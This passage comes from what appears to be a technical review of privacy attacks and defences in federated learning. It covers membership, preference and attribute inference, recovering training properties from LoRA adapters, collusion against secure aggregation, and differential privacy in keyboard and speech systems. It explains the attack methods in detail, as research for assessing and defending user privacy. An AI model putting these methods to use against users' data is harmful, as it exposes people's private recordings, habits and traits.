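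What that model leaked depended on which part was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning only the part that turns sound codes into audio left the speaker attack almost perfect but reduced the AUC for single recordings from 0.896 to 0.685. Fine-tuning only the language model that chooses the codes reduced the speaker AUC from 0.98 to 0.728, while the AUC for single recordings was still 0.818. A client that returned only one part might therefore mainly expose either its user's voice or particular recordings, depending on the part.

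The contrast with the near-chance results on large audio models fits the argument that fine-tuning on little data exposes more, but the studies used different models, data and attacks. Attacking the same model before and after fine-tuning it on one person's recordings would test this better.

### Membership attacks during federated training

A server can follow a client's loss on a record over many rounds, which reveals more than a single finished model does. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks of this kind on image classifiers trained by ten clients for up to 100 rounds. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best attack found about 12% of a client's records when the CIFAR-100 photos were spread evenly across clients, and 76% when each client had a very different mix of subjects.

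Some of this increase may come from the uneven split of data between clients itself. If one client holds nearly all the tractor pictures, an attacker who knows this can guess who owns a given tractor picture. But people's phones hold very different data, so the uneven case is probably closer to real use.

In the proposed defence, CoFedMID, several clients cooperate. In each round, each of them trains mainly on some of its classes, so it uses any one record less often. They also add noise that cancels out when the server averages their models. For example, if two clients have equal weight, one adds 0.05 to a number in its model and the other subtracts 0.05 from the same number in its own.

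With two defended clients, the best attack's rate fell from 12% to 3%, and with five it fell to 0.5%. Classification accuracy, originally 46%, fell by one percentage point with two defended clients and by three with five. With two defended clients and the most uneven data, the best attack's rate fell from 76% to 0.2%.

The results are weaker against a server that knows which clients are cooperating, because it can average their models itself and remove the noise. Bai and colleagues tested this attack and concluded that the defence still worked. In one test on CIFAR-100, the defence did lower the attack's AUC from 0.68 to 0.55. However, at the strict threshold where its guesses are most reliable, the attack found about 5.4% of records with the defence and 1.5% without it.

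A participant that interferes with training can also infer membership. In *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025), malicious clients train on a target record with the wrong label and mix in ordinary gradients so that their updates don't look unusual. If an honest client holds the same record with the right label, its training pulls the global model back towards the right answer. The attackers then check whether the global model still classifies the record correctly. If it does, this suggests that an honest client has the record, but the attackers can't tell which one.

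## Preferences and habits revealed outside speech

An attacker can use membership inference to learn whether a client's data included a particular record. An advertiser or a rival shop may care more about what is most common in that data, such as a shop's best-selling product or a person's usual expression in selfies. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2023) showed in *PPA* how a server can infer this from a client's model, using a method they called a preference profiling attack.

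### The most common class in a client's data

A model that has trained on thousands of pictures of food makes small errors on new ones. Training it on more food therefore changes its weights much less than training it on something it has rarely seen. The server can retrain a client's model on one class at a time and see which class changes it least.

If a classifier ignores its input and has only one bias for each class, training it on a client's pictures, 90% of food and 10% of clothing, ends when it gives food a probability of 0.9 and clothing 0.1. By the formula from the keyboard attack, one more food picture then produces gradients of −0.1 and +0.1, whose sizes add up to 0.2. One more clothing picture produces +0.9 and −0.9, whose sizes add up to 1.8. In this model, the total falls linearly as the class becomes more common. Zhou and colleagues also found a linear relationship in real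 networks when they trained nine recognisers on two kinds of handwritten digit in proportions from 1:9 to 9:1.

The full attack has four steps.

1. The server collects a small public set of examples of every class.
2. When a client returns its model θ, the server retrains a copy on each class c, which gives θ′_c. It then calculates the model's sensitivity to that class, S_c = Σ|θ − θ′_c|/α, where α is the learning rate and the sum runs over all the weights.
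3. It compares these sensitivities with those of the model it had sent the client, and gives the differences to a classifier. The server has already trained this classifier on shadow models with known favourites.
4. It accepts the answer once the classifier has named the same class for several rounds in a row.

Step 3 works poorly in ordinary federated learning because the global model has already learned every class from other clients, so one client's training changes its sensitivities only slightly. The server therefore also manipulates the averaging by combining the target's model with a few others that have seen little of the target's favourite class, and sends the result only to the target. The target's device has to relearn that class, which sharply reduces the model's sensitivity to it. The server forges no weights, and the digit model's accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 90.2%, so a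 client would be unlikely to notice unless it compared models with another client.

In a shopping test with ten simulated shops of 4,000 records each, the attack identified the top category 78% of the time. But Zhou and colleagues ran it on one randomly chosen shop, whose top category was food, so an attacker who always guessed food might also have done well.

A better test used facial expressions. The researchers attacked seven users, each with a different favourite among seven expressions, so a random guess would be right one time in seven. The attack identified the favourite 89% of the time when ten users took part in the training, 82% with 50 users and 83% with 100. In a similar test on four users, accuracy barely changed when clients trained for 20 passes over their data instead of one. The amount of public data mattered more, with accuracy falling from 86% with 150 photos per expression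 to 67.5% with 20.

These users had very strong favourites, with one expression in about 62% of their photos. In tests on other images, the attack did badly when the top two classes were nearly equally common. The users were also artificial. The collection has about 30,000 photos of many different people, so ten users with 4,000 each must have shared some, and none had a gallery of one person's selfies.

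The attack can also look for the rarest class, which Zhou and colleagues describe as the one the user dislikes. But the attack measures what is in the data, not the reasons for it, and someone may buy no cosmetics from a shop because they buy them elsewhere. The researchers' suggestion that a user with many disgusted expressions probably has a negative personality is similarly weak.

Recommenders may leak less about their users if they upload less data. In *FedCRF* (2026), clients keep their users' purchase histories and upload only item embeddings, lists of numbers that represent products. The paper tests an attacker who intercepts these embeddings and uses similar products to infer what else the same user bought. The attacker's F1 scores were very low on every data set. However, this attacker compares the embeddings with each other and doesn't examine how a client's training changed them.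 If training mostly changes the embeddings of products the user bought, those changes could reveal the purchases, much as a keyboard's update reveals typed words.

### Filling in a hidden column

Some clients hold tables of records, such as a hospital's bills or a census office's returns. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2025) studies models that predict a number from such a table. The attacker wants one hidden column, such as whether each person smokes, and already knows everything else in every record, including the number the model predicts. An insurer that has its customers' bills and ages but not their smoking habits might be in this position, but a stranger would not.

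The attacker tries each possible value of the hidden column and keeps the one that makes the model's prediction most accurate. Suppose a client's model predicts yearly medical charges as $250 for each year of age, plus $24,000 for smokers. If a 40-year-old has charges of $33,000, the attacker infers that they smoke, because the model predicts $34,000 for a smoker of that age and $10,000 for a non-smoker.

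The attacker goes wrong only when the model's error on a record is at least half the effect of the hidden trait, here $12,000. If E is the model's mean squared error and θ_s is the effect of the trait, at most a fraction 4E/θ_s² of the records can have errors that large. This gives a guarantee for linear models:

attack accuracy ≥ 1 − 4E/θ_s²

If the typical error, √E, is $6,000, the attacker is right about at least 75% of the records. If it is $12,000, no minimum is guaranteed, although the attack may still work.

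The attack therefore works best on a model that fits the client's own records closely. The global model is a compromise between clients, so Diana and colleagues tried to recover the model that the client would reach by training alone. For a linear model, the recovery can be exact. For example, the data of the single-weight client from earlier fit 2.0 best. In one round the client starts at 1.0 and returns 1.2, and in another it starts at 1.5 and returns 1.6. Its changes are +0.2 and +0.1, and a straight line through them, plotted against the starting weights, reaches zero at 2.0. With d weights, the attacker needs d + 1 exchanges, provided the client uses all its data in every step.

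For neural networks, a passive attacker uses the last model that the client returned. An active server can mount a stronger attack by sending the client its own model back, slightly adjusted, instead of the average. The client then keeps training on its data alone until the model fits that data very closely.

The table shows how often each attack filled in the hidden column correctly. The older attack looks for the values whose gradients best match the client's updates.

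| Data | Clients | Hidden column | Older attack, passive | Client's last model | Active server, 50 extra rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical charges, 1,339 records | 2 | Smoker or not | 87% | 96% | 97% |
| Income in Louisiana, 15,982 records | 10 | Gender | 60% | 75% | 94% |
| Income across the US, 332,900 records | 51 | Gender | 55% | 56% | 78% |

Only about one person in five in this widely used public medical data set smokes, so always guessing "non-smoker" would be right about 80% of the time. The new passive attack's advantage over this baseline is about 0.8, and the older attack's is about 0.36.

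Differences between clients help the attacker because each client's model learns patterns specific to that client's data. Suppose men earn $20,000 more than women at one client and $20,000 less at another. In a single averaged model, these gaps cancel out, so the model is useless for guessing gender. Each client's own model keeps its gap, which lets the attacker infer gender. When Diana and colleagues made the Louisiana clients more different from one another, every attack improved, and in the most extreme case their passive attack beat the older one by more than 20 percentage points.

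But the researchers created those differences themselves, by dividing the records in a way that tied gender more closely to income. In the nationwide data, each client was a state or Puerto Rico, which is a more natural division, and the passive attack was right only 56% of the time. Those clients were also about four times as large on average, and larger clients were harder to attack because a model can't fit a large number of records as closely. The clients at greatest risk from a server that only watches are therefore probably small organisations with unusual data.

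More local training weakened the older attack, which did no better than guessing when clients made five passes over their data. It made no difference to the new passive attack on the returned model. Early tests suggested that the older attack works better on models that choose between categories. For example, if a model predicts only whether someone is well paid, and being a man always raises that prediction, the new attack labels every well-paid person a man.

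### Muscle, motion and location data

Researchers have tested privacy much less for health and wearable devices than for images and text. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (2025) found that most of the studies it reviewed treated basic federated learning as private enough. Two newer studies tried to identify people or devices from the models clients produce.

*Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding* (Malcolm, Uribe and Yamagami, 2025) uses electromyography (EMG), which records the electrical activity of muscles. A model with only 128 weights converted signals from 64 sensors on a person's forearm into cursor movements. Such signals can be very sensitive, and Malcolm and colleagues cite work that reconstructed typed passwords from them with over 91% accuracy.

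The attacker received six versions of each person's model from the end of training. It trained a classifier on all the versions but one and tried to identify the owner of the one left out. In a simulation with recordings from 14 people, the attacker was always right when each person had trained their model alone and never right when the models came from federated training.

A score of 0% is worse than guessing, which would be right about 7% of the time. The test itself probably explains this. The federated models had all converged to nearly the same weights, so the classifier had little to go on except the number of examples. Leaving out one version gave its owner five examples and everyone else six, which made the right answer the least likely guess. The result shows that these models were hard to tell apart by their weights. The attacker never subtracted the global model, so the test didn't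 measure whether the changes each person made in a round were also hard to tell apart.

The researchers then ran a live study in which 16 people used the system one after another, each starting their training from the model the previous person had left. The attack was still less accurate on federated models than on models that people trained alone, but only by 25 to 33 percentage points. The federated models also controlled the cursor much worse and stayed close to their starting weights, so the attack may have been less accurate on them mainly because they had learned less about their users.

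Akarma, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, used phone-style motion data from 30 people doing six activities, such as walking, to stand in for the sensors in connected cars. An honest-but-curious server saved the updates from ten clients for eight rounds, labelled by sender. It trained classifiers on them, then tried to identify the sender of each update in the next 12 rounds. Three kinds of classifier were right almost 100% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

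The researchers, however, pooled everyone's recordings and divided them among the ten clients so that each had a different mix of activities, which means a client did not represent one person. The server therefore probably recognised a client's mix of activities, such as mostly walking, rather than the way someone walks. This still leaks habits, since a person's mix of activities may be fairly stable, but the study can't show whether the attack would distinguish two people with the same routine. The server also needs earlier labelled updates from the same clients, so the attack would mainly help it recognise a client whose label had since disappeared.

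Akarma and colleagues report that clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a set limit, reduced the attack's accuracy to 12.7%. But clipping changes only an update's length, and their attacker rescales every update to a length of one before classifying it, so a clipped update would look identical to the original. The drop must have another cause, perhaps that smaller contributions changed the course of the training, so it is weak evidence that clipping hides clients.

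*Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that reconstructs a user's locations from gradients, tested on three real data sets. A follow-up, *Extracting Spatiotemporal Data from Gradients with Large Language Models* (2024), notes that accurate reconstruction had been difficult without prior knowledge about the data, and uses language models to help. A model that predicts someone's next stop from a fixed list of places may be easier to attack than either paper assumes. If its output layer has one bias for each place, those biases would reveal the places visited, just as a keyboard model's biases reveal typed words.

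### Why adapters are hard to compare

The two thin matrices in a LoRA adapter, B and A, are called its factors, and many different pairs of factors have the same product, BA. With rank 1, the factors (1, 2) and (6, 4) give a matrix with the rows (6, 4) and (12, 8). The factors (2, 4) and (3, 2) give exactly the same matrix. At any higher rank r, the same is true for every invertible r by r matrix G:

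(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

Two adapters that change a model in the same way may contain completely different numbers. A classifier that an attacker trains on the raw factors may therefore learn to recognise differences in the starting values instead of effects of the data.

In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) compared several ways around this ambiguity. Multiplying the factors out removes it but produces a very large matrix. Rotating each pair of factors to line up with a reference pair removes only part of it. Keeping only the singular values, which measure how strongly the adapter acts along each of its r main directions, gives a compact representation that doesn't depend on the factorisation but omits the directions themselves. For example, reversing the sign of B reverses every change to the model but leaves the singular values the same. Their own network, GL-net, shrinks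 each factor before multiplying them, so its output depends only on the product.

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) instead converts every adapter to a standard form before passing it to a classifier. It writes the product of the adapter's two factors as a sum of r parts, each with a strength, an output direction and an input direction. Both pairs of factors in the rank-1 example give a strength of 16.1 and the directions (0.45, 0.89) and (0.83, 0.55). To avoid building the large matrix, the method splits each factor into perpendicular directions and a small r by r matrix, then multiplies the two small matrices. The result has the same strengths as the full product, and in the paper's test this was about 93 times faster than the direct calculation.

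### What the weights reveal

These methods infer general properties of the training data from an adapter's finished weights, unlike the attacks that recover text from its gradients. Putterman and colleagues trained thousands of adapters to test them. One set had 3,900 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, each fine-tuned on 21 photos of one celebrity. The attacker had to predict five yes-or-no traits of the person, such as facial hair. A second set was fine-tuned on pictures of up to ten kinds of object, and a third, for a language model, was fine-tuned on science questions from up to 19 sources.

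| What the attacker sees | Celebrity's traits | Which objects | Number of kinds of object | Which text sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | 72.4% | 49.6% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Factors lined up with a reference | 87.2% | 87.8% | 35.2% | 55.0% |
| Singular values only | 77.3% | 65.6% | 73.1% | 55.1% |
| Multiplied-out matrices | 89.1% | 88.9% | 31.6% | 62.5% |
| GL-net | 91.3% | 90.4% | 46.8% | 60.5% |

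The classifier with raw factors scored 72.4% on the celebrities in every run, so it had probably learned only to give the most common answers. If that is the baseline, GL-net's advantage is about 0.68.

The third column effectively measures the size of the training set, since each kind of object added the same number of pictures. Singular values did best here, which fits an earlier attack by Salama and colleagues (2024), who found that the size of these values varies with the amount of training data. The amount of data used to train a personal adapter may show how heavily someone uses a feature. A server that runs FedAvg usually knows this amount already, because it gives more weight to clients with more examples, but someone who downloads a published adapter doesn't.

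Inferring private information was much harder from text than from pictures. Han and colleagues found the same, with an AUC of 0.90 for celebrities' traits but only 0.61 for the emotions in text used to fine-tune a language model.

Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, tested whether an attacker could tell the general subject of the text used to train an adapter. Rane fine-tuned a small language model on 18 public data sets in five domains (medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories), making two adapters per data set, 36 in all. The attacker had to name an adapter's domain without having seen the other adapter from the same data set. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

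Summary statistics of the weights gave the right domain 42% of the time. With only 18 data sets, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, so the method may be no better than chance. Rane got better results by giving the models 200 neutral prompts, such as a request to describe a morning routine. The models' internal activity revealed the domain 61% of the time and their written answers 64%. Someone who can only chat with a fine-tuned model could therefore learn what it was trained on. The weight statistics used singular values without their directions. That approach had also done poorly on the celebrities, so a better analysis of the same weights might have closed the gap.

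The attacker matched adapters trained on the same data set almost perfectly, even when Rane trained them on separate samples of it, but found it far harder to name the data set's subject. If people's writing differs as consistently as these data sets do, an attacker might link two of a person's adapters without being able to tell what the person writes about.

### From laboratory adapters to users' adapters

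In all three studies, the researchers trained the adapters themselves, and they trained the attack on adapters made in much the same way as its targets. Published adapters vary much more because their creators choose different base models, ranks and training settings. Creators also sometimes merge several adapters into one, and Han and colleagues didn't cover merged adapters.

Some of these differences matter less than others. Putterman and colleagues trained GL-net on rank-4 adapters, and it also worked well on most other ranks up to 32. Han and colleagues trained an attacker on adapters for one version of Stable Diffusion and tested it on adapters for the next. Its macro-F1 score, which gives rare and common traits equal weight, was 0.48, compared with 0.50 for an attacker trained on the right version, though the two versions are closely related. Rane's attack, which used weight statistics,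 failed when the rank changed, labelling all five rank-64 adapters as medical.

A federated server avoids most of these problems because it chooses the base model, the rank and the training settings, and can make its own practice adapters to match. The factorisation problem should also be milder. Putterman et al. and Rane started each adapter from its own random values, whereas clients in a federated round usually start from the same B and A. After brief training, their factors will still be close to that common start, so the server can compare them directly. The poor results with raw factors therefore don't show that federated adapters are safe.

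The larger uncertainty is how closely the training data resemble what real users would supply. A real user might supply about twenty-one photos of one person, so the celebrity result may carry over fairly well, although celebrities' photos are unlikely to resemble ordinary selfies. Each of Rane's adapters was trained on 1.5 million tokens, roughly a million words, about one subject. Someone who types 1,000 words a day would need about three years to write that much, and would write about many subjects.

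## What secure aggregation, noise and withheld layers protect

A client can hide its update in a sum with other clients' updates, add random noise to it, or keep part of its model on the device. The table shows what each protection does against three kinds of observer when it works as intended.

| Protection | Server that follows the protocol | Other participants | Someone with only the global model |
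|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Gets the sum but not the separate updates | Get the same average as before | Gets the same model as before |
| Noise that the server adds to the average | Still sees every update | Can learn only a limited amount about any one user | Can learn only a limited amount about any one user |
| Noise that each device adds | Can learn only a limited amount from each update | Same limit or better | Same limit or better |
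| Withheld layers | Doesn't get those layers | Don't get an average of those layers | Doesn't get those layers |

### How masks cancel in a sum

The best-known secure aggregation protocol, which Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in 2017, hides each update by adding random numbers that cancel when the server sums the updates.

The three clients' updates were +0.2, −0.1 and +0.5, which are 20, −10 and 50 in hundredths. All the arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock's does at 12, so 138 becomes 38 and −95 becomes 5.

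1. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number from 0 to 99. Suppose clients 1 and 2 agree on 37, clients 1 and 3 on 81, and clients 2 and 3 on 64.
2. In each pair, the client with the lower number adds the secret to its update and the other subtracts it.
3. The server adds up what it receives.

| Client | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | +37 + 81 | 38 |
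| 2 | −10 | −37 + 64 | 17 |
| 3 | 50 | −81 − 64 | 5 |
| Sum | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The sum is 0.60, the same as without masks. The server can't infer anything about client 1's update from the 38 it receives, because any other update could have produced 38 with a different pair of masks.

If client 3 loses its connection before sending, the server's total is 38 + 17 = 55, but the other two updates add up to only 10. The remaining 45 comes from masks that client 3's masked update would have cancelled. The clients give each other encrypted shares of their secrets at the start so that those still connected can help the server remove the leftover masks.

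The pairs also need to agree on secrets that the server can't learn, although phones usually communicate only through the server. They exchange public keys, but a server that replaced those keys with its own could work out every mask. Zhang and colleagues therefore state Gboard's guarantee on the condition that the server and enough of the phones follow the protocol and that the key exchange works correctly.

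### What the server can still learn from the sum

Secure aggregation protects a client only if enough honest clients contribute to the sum, because colluding clients can subtract their own updates from it. Google's engineers use code review to enforce a minimum group size for each Gboard training task.

A dishonest server can get around the protection without breaking any masks, as Shi and colleagues' server did by singling out one client. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists related attacks from 2022 and 2023, in which the server sends clients different models or adds devices it controls.

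Even an honest server may learn something sensitive from the sum. Suppose 500 phones each train for one step on 100 typed words, and the model assigns an unusual place name a probability of one in a million at each position. The name's expected count over all 50,000 positions is 0.05. If one person typed it once, the summed gradient for that word's bias is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95, which can be negative only if somebody typed the word. Secure aggregation hides who typed it, but a rare enough word may identify the person anyway. The sentences that Shrikanth and colleagues recovered also came from a mixture of clients' gradients, which is what secure aggregation gives the server.

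### Separating the sums in a network without a server

Some federated systems have no central server. Each device, or node, averages its model with those of its neighbours, using secure aggregation so that it sees only the average. In September 2026, Yu and colleagues showed that nodes can sometimes recover individual models from these averages by sharing what they see with each other, even if they follow the protocol.

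In the simplest case, a node has only one honest neighbour and can isolate that neighbour's contribution by subtracting everyone else's. The new attack handles nodes with several honest neighbours, whose shares in each average are hidden. Suppose three colluding nodes have the same two honest neighbours, A and B. One weight is 1.2 in A's model and 1.5 in B's, and another is 0.8 in A's and 0.4 in B's. After subtracting their own contributions, the colluders have these results.

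| Colluder | Hidden share of A | Hidden share of B | Result for one weight | Result for another weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.05 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.975 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.675 | 0.30 |

In both columns of results, the first two numbers add up to three times the third. The same relation holds for every weight in the model, because it holds for the hidden shares. The colluders can therefore find this relation in their results and use it to recover the shares.

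The shares are small whole numbers when counted in quarters. The smallest columns that fit the relation are (1, 2, 1), (2, 1, 1), (0, 3, 1) and (3, 0, 1). If the colluders know that both neighbours are connected to all three of them, they can rule out the two columns that contain a zero. They then solve for the models and get 1.2 and 1.5 for one weight and 0.8 and 0.4 for the other. They may not know which neighbour each model belongs to.

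Real networks have more nodes and more possible shares, so Yu and colleagues search for such patterns with lattice reduction, a standard method for attacking ciphers. In ten-node networks with six colluding nodes, the search produced about 1,500 candidates on average, and the candidates included all the true shares in 98% of trials. With eight colluding nodes, the average fell to 18 candidates.

The attack therefore needs at least as many colluders as honest nodes they are trying to separate. It reveals the most in the first round, when all nodes start from the same known model and the colluders can subtract it to get each node's update. In later rounds, they recover a node's trained model but not the model it started from. Participants in a system with a central server can't use this method, because they all receive the same average, so colluding gives them no second equation.

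Noise added to each average mostly stopped the attack, although a noise-tolerant version still found 25% to 50% of the true shares. When each node added noise to its own model, the colluders could still separate the models, but they recovered noisy versions.

### What differential privacy guarantees

The exact definition of differential privacy uses two numbers, ε and δ. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring data sets D and D′ and any set E of possible outputs,

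Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Suppose ε is 1, δ is negligible, and an attacker's test flags a speaker 10% of the time when her recordings are in the training data. The test must then also flag her at least 3.7% of the time when they aren't, since e¹ is about 2.7. In systems with millions of users, δ, the allowance for failure, is usually one in a billion or less.

To meet the definition, engineers first clip each update to a maximum length C, then add random noise in proportion to C. Without clipping, one unusual update could be large enough to be detectable despite any fixed amount of noise.

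The guarantee's protection depends on how "neighbouring" data sets are defined. If they differ by one record, the guarantee hides whether a particular recording was used. If they differ by everything one user contributed, it hides whether that user took part. When δ is zero, a guarantee of ε for one record weakens to kε for a person with k records. A speaker with 100 recordings and ε = 1 for each therefore has a total ε of 100, which gives no protection in practice. Her accent is in all 100 recordings, so hiding any one of them doesn't hide the accent. Zhang and colleagues chose user-level protection for Gboard for this reason.

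The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it to the sum, it protects users against other participants and anyone who downloads the model, but not against the server, which has already seen the updates. If each device adds enough noise to protect its own update, users are protected against the server too, but the noise accumulates. With 6,500 phones, the noise in the sum is √6,500, or about 81, times as large as if the server had added it once. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a choice between excessive noise on each device and trust in an honest provider.

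Secure aggregation allows a compromise in which each of the 6,500 phones adds noise with 1/81 of the full standard deviation. That is too little to hide the phone's own update, but the server sees only the sum of the updates, in which the combined noise reaches full strength. If the masks fail, each update is protected only by its own phone's small share of the noise.

### How certain an attacker can be

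With noise on the device, we can calculate a limit that no attack can exceed. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard*, give the definition for this case, which is called local differential privacy. For any two possible inputs S and S′ and any message y that the device might send,

Pr(Q(S) = y) ≤ e^ε Pr(Q(S′) = y)

Suppose the server knows that an update came from either Anna or Ben, and that both are equally likely. Let a be the probability that Anna's data would produce this update and b the probability that Ben's would. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from Anna is a/(a + b). If the guarantee covers all of a user's data, a can be at most e^ε times b, so the server's certainty is at most

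e^ε/(1 + e^ε)

With N equally likely candidates, the same argument gives a limit of e^ε/(e^ε + N − 1).

| ε | Limit with 2 candidates | Limit with 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 50% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 23% |

An ε of 8 therefore rules out almost nothing when the attacker has only two suspects, but it still gives some protection when there are many. These are worst cases, and actual attacks may be much less successful. But ε adds up over rounds, so a phone that sends eight updates with ε = 1 may reach the bottom row.

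### Why a personal model can't also be anonymous

A personalised model is useful because it differs from the model another user would get, but differential privacy for a single user requires the released model to be nearly as likely to have come from anyone else.

The conflict follows from the same formula. Suppose there are 100 kinds of voice, and a model that suits one kind suits none of the others. Let p be the probability that a client's noisy model suits its own kind. The definition then requires that the same client also gets a model suited to each of the other 99 kinds with probability at least p/e^ε. All these probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so

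p ≤ e^ε/(e^ε + 99)

With ε = 1, at most 2.7% of clients would get a suitable model, compared with 1% if the server handed out models at random. With ε = 8, the limit rises to 97%, but an attacker could also identify a client's kind of voice up to 97% of the time. These limits apply to every procedure that meets the definition, so a better way of adding noise can't avoid them.

The argument applies only to a model that leaves the device. *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (Bietti, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that publishes a noisy shared part, while each device calculates the personal part itself. The system meets a weaker requirement called joint differential privacy, which applies the usual limit to what everyone except user i receives but not to the model that user i keeps. Even if all the other users pool their data and models,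 they can learn only a limited amount about user i.

In their method, a prediction uses the sum of a shared weight w and a personal weight θ. In every round, each client takes these steps:

1. It calculates how both weights should change to fit its data.
2. It changes θ on the device and keeps it there.
3. It clips the gradient for w and sends it to the server, which averages the gradients, adds noise and publishes the new w.

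The personal part can also correct for the noise. Suppose a user's best weight is 2.0 and the shared weight should be 1.2, but noise makes it 1.3. The phone then learns a personal weight of 0.7 instead of 0.8, and the prediction is the same. Bietti and colleagues can adjust how much the system learns centrally and how much on the device. Relying more on the device reduces the accuracy lost to noise, but users with little data then benefit less from everyone else's.

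In this method the server adds the noise, so it sees each client's clipped gradient and could apply the attacks on updates to it. Protecting users from the server as well would require secure aggregation or noise added on the devices. The guarantee also lapses if others get access to the user's own model, for example because the user publishes an adapter or a company keeps personal models on its servers. The scheme exactly fits a phone that downloads a noisy global model, fine-tunes it and returns nothing.

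### The cost in speech recognition

A noisy shared model is useful only if it still recognises speech well. Pelikan, Azam and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition*, measured at Apple how much noise reduced the accuracy of a recogniser with about 250 million weights. They first trained it on 100 hours of audiobooks, then on recordings from 34,753 volunteers, with each speaker as a client and an average of 1,024 clients per round.

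| Training | Share of words wrong | ε in the experiment | ε for a larger population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks only | 61.2% | – | – |
| Federated, without noise | 19.1% | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Federated, less noise | 20.4% | 120 million | 7.2, with 70 million users |
| Federated, more noise | 23.7% | 11 million | 4.5, with 7 million users |

The researchers calculated ε for 70 million people without training on that many, assuming that about 205,000 people took part in each round and that the model learned just as well. In a larger group, each person contributes less to the average, while the noise in the average stays the same. The noise on each weight was 0.3% of the largest change that one speaker could make to the sum in the experiment, and it would be 61% with 205,000 people.

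The word error rates therefore come from real training, but the useful privacy guarantees depend on an assumption. That assumption is cautious in one respect, because a model normally learns better with more speakers per round. A language with only a few hundred thousand users could not get a similar guarantee at this accuracy.

The clipping method mattered as much as the amount of noise. With one clipping limit for the whole model, the lower noise level gave an error rate of 31.1%. Updates to the attention layers were about ten times smaller than those to some other parts, so the noise obscured them. When Pelikan and colleagues gave each layer its own limit, according to its size, the error rate fell to 20.4% with the same total noise.

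### Noise against the gender attack

*User-Level Differential Privacy against Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition* (Feng, Peri and Narayanan, 2022) tested whether noise added on the device stops the attack that infers gender from updates to an emotion recogniser. Without noise, the attacker was right 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the recordings and the input features. With ε = 50 and one update per client, this fell to between 52% and 69%, against 50% for guessing. The emotion recogniser lost at most two percentage points of accuracy.

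At ε = 50, an attacker who collected all of a client's updates reached 82.3% in one case. Each client took part in about 20 of the 200 rounds, and averaging 20 updates reduces the noise by a factor of about 4.5 but keeps the trace of the speaker's gender. At ε = 10 and below, extra updates helped the attacker little, but at ε = 5 the recogniser lost three to nine points.

The formal guarantee contributes almost nothing to these results. By the formula above, an ε of 50 allows near-certainty. The researchers also set δ to 0.5, which a system could satisfy by publishing a client's raw data half the time. Their formula would have required about four times as much noise for a δ of one in 100,000. Despite the paper's title, the neighbouring data sets differ by one sample, so the guarantee protects individual recordings rather than users.

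The remaining result shows how well one attack works against noise, but the attacker had trained only on updates without noise. An attacker who added the same noise to the practice updates would probably do better, just as Kalikman and colleagues revived a text attack that noise had stopped.

### What Gboard uses

Google combines these protections in its keyboard. It first released a language model with a formal guarantee in February 2022, for Spanish. In June 2023, it released a US English model that used secure aggregation, noise from the phones and noise from the server together. Zhang and colleagues report its user-level guarantee on a different scale, as ρ = 0.25, compared with ρ = 1.31 for the previous version. The standard conversion is

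ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With a δ of one in ten billion, this gives an ε of about 5 for the newer model and about 12 for the older one.

*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, all of Gboard's released language models trained on user data had differential privacy guarantees. It describes a system in which a trusted server adds the noise centrally, so the guarantee protected users against people who obtained the model. At earlier stages, users relied on Google's access controls.

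The method also limits the size of the model. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) puts the largest models that phones can reliably train in this way at about 10 million weights, a twenty-fifth the size of Apple's speech recogniser. For its larger proofreading model, Google instead trains a small model on phones with differential privacy and uses it to choose artificial examples to train the large one.

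Google has used noise added on the device to find new words for the keyboard's dictionary. In the system Sun and colleagues describe, the server builds up common words one character at a time. If many people have typed words starting with "COV", a phone whose owner typed "COVID-19" sends a vote for "COVI", with noise added. The ε was 10 for each vote on the device and 0.315 after the server had combined votes from 15 million users. With an ε of 10, a server that reads a single vote can tell which of two possibilities is true with up to 99.995% certainty, so the protection comes mainly from combining many users' votes. The guarantee also covers only one word, though each user could contribute up to 60.

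*Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) listed verifying the server's privacy guarantees as a main unsolved problem. Google addresses it by using sealed hardware for some Gboard training. According to Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, outsiders can inspect all the server software that affects privacy, provided that the processors from AMD, Intel and others work correctly. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes how Google combined the hardware with a new secure aggregation protocol for collecting statistics, which reduces its dependence on the chips.

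### Keeping the upper layers on the device

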